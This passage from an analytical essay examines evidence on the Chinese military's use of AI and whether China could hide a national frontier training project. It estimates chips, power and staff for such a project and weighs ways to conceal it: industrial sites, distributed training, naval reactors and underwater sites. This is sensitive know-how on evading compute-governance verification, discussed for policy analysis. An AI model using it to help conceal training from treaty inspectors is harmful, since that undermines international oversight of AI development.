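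Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, have used larger samples. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations from January 2023 to December 2024. It concentrates on the 338 organisations that won more than one. Firms that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did. But counting contracts gives a small software job the same weight as a large system, and CSET still considers state-owned enterprises the leaders in this market.

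For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Both samples end a month before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so they can't show how far the PLA adopted it afterwards. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a more recent CSET review of three years of documents, which found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

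A procurement request shows what a military unit wanted, and a contract award shows who was supposed to supply it, but neither proves that the system works. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records but couldn't establish that all the products had been built, according to The Jerusalem Post. The records also omit secret purchases. A contract that names DeepSeek's model doesn't show that the company took part, and neither does a local government's use of the model.

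Outsiders therefore know little about how the PLA uses AI, but this probably has little effect on estimates of the capability gap. If the PLA had a much better model of its own, its units would have less reason to ask for DeepSeek. The blogger gleech cites similar evidence: state-sponsored Chinese hackers used closed American models for sensitive operations, even though this gave the Americans a full log of the attack. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a classified model might be off limits to such users. A PLA request for thousands of chips and the staff to train models on them would be a much stronger sign of a military frontier lab.

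### Could China hide a national project?

A secret frontier project would need chips, electricity, buildings and probably several hundred specialists. The number of chips depends on how soon the training run has to finish. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses this formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (gH + gS + gI)

If a training run takes longer than a certain time, a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. That limit depends on the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, it is about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed AI progress, it would be about two years.

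The table uses Parshall's assumptions about chip speed and power. The last column compares each project with the roughly 2 million H100e inside China.

| Training run | Duration | H100s needed | Power, with cooling | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 months | 11,000 | 17 MW | 0.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 months | 107,000 | 171 MW | 5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 years | 20,000 | 32 MW | 1% |

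Even the smallest of these projects would use about five to ten times the estimated computation of Kimi K3.1 Pro's main training run. Using Huawei's chips would roughly double the power needed, judging by the Horinger estimate.

#### Chips and purchases

National chip counts are far too imprecise to reveal any of these projects. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone are 1.3 million H100e apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China.

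Large purchases do leave traces. Bloomberg found plans to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, enough for the largest project in the table. According to The Decoder, the plans didn't explain how the developers would get the chips. C4ADS also found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents about data centres. But officials described these projects openly, and the planners of a secret one would presumably be more careful.

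#### Buildings and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, in satellite images because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling equipment. The evidence for that limit is thin, since it comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. If a government actively hid a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

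The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identified 37 large new sites worldwide, including 18 in the United States and six in China. China may be building fewer, or researchers may be missing more of the sites there.

A state could hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that the extra load would escape notice if the factory used at least five times as much power as the data centre. On that assumption, about 50 American industrial sites could each hide a 32-megawatt data centre. China makes more than half the world's steel and aluminium, so it has many more candidates. A large smelter can draw over a gigawatt, enough to hide a 200-megawatt data centre.

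A government could also spread the training run over many small sites. Parshall estimates that 12 sites with 2,048 chips each could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years. Each would draw only 3.3 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably find. Finishing in 4.5 months would take about 65 such sites.

Splitting a run also wastes computation, because the sites train separate copies of the model and combine them only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run would need 4,706 sites of 16 chips and cost $3.8 billion. A single data centre could train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and estimated that training would need at most 298 such sites over two years, so these estimates are far from settled. The 16-chip limit comes from a proposed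 treaty, and a government hiding its own project could use larger sites.

Parshall's method for finding hidden loads in power data relies on meters and grid records that the inspector can trust. It could help Beijing find an illegal private project, but it wouldn't help foreigners find a government one, because the Chinese state owns the main grid companies. A project might not need the grid at all, because some naval reactors can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

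Underwater sites are a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that large training runs need too much hands-on repair to be done underwater. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Building an underwater site would also require specialised ships, which outsiders can track.

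#### People

Staff are harder to hide than chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect a very dispersed network to need many accomplices, any of whom could talk. Specialists may also reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb.

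An analyst could also check whether the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's papers, and their counterparts at other labs, are still publishing. A few researchers going silent would mean little, since companies publish less than they used to and researchers leave to found start-ups. If dozens of senior authors from several labs stopped publishing in the same year and none appeared at a new employer, that would be a serious warning. No published study seems to have run this check.

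#### How likely is it?

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that a vast military complex near the capital could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence. He concedes there is no public evidence of large-scale computing there, but adds that a covert programme would conceal it. The second point is true, but it means that a lack of evidence could never count against the theory.

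Rahman takes the opposite view, that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to hide. This is convincing for sites of several hundred megawatts or more, but less so for the projects in the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade.

A project may be easiest to hide in a data centre that outsiders already know about. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's acknowledgement that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. The chips estimated to be running at Horinger could complete 10^27 FLOP in about six months.

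Such a run could produce a model well ahead of China's public ones. It probably wouldn't put China ahead of the United States, because Colossus 2 could do the same amount of computation in about two weeks.

### Biased observers and repeated rumours

The evidence on Chinese models is poor partly because "everyone has a horse in the race", as gleech puts it. An American lab that wants tighter chip controls benefits if China seems close behind, but it would rather its customers thought the gap was large. Chinese founders and government testers such as CAISI also have a stake. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders say China is about two years behind because of its shortage of computing power, a much longer lag than any recent test has found. Founders have reason to stress the shortage when they want help getting chips and to play it down when they are raising money.

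Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Moonshot's admission that K3 trailed the best American models, therefore deserve extra weight.

Analysts who read mainly English sources can miss even official Chinese figures. For example, ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of China's computing power left out the government's own total, which a reader later pointed out.

Rumours about open weights show how a short gap in the evidence can lead to a false story. In spring 2026, *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* said several labs had paused their open releases within about 60 days of each other, with nearly identical public messages. It said the government might have instructed them all to pause, but that other explanations were more likely. The story fitted existing speculation. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*,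 notes that observers had been speculating since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force labs to close their models.

New releases soon showed that the rumour was wrong. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights for its May evaluation, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot followed with K3. Analysts had mistaken a pause of about two months for a change of policy. They could have checked whether the pause was unusual by comparing it with each lab's earlier gaps between open releases.
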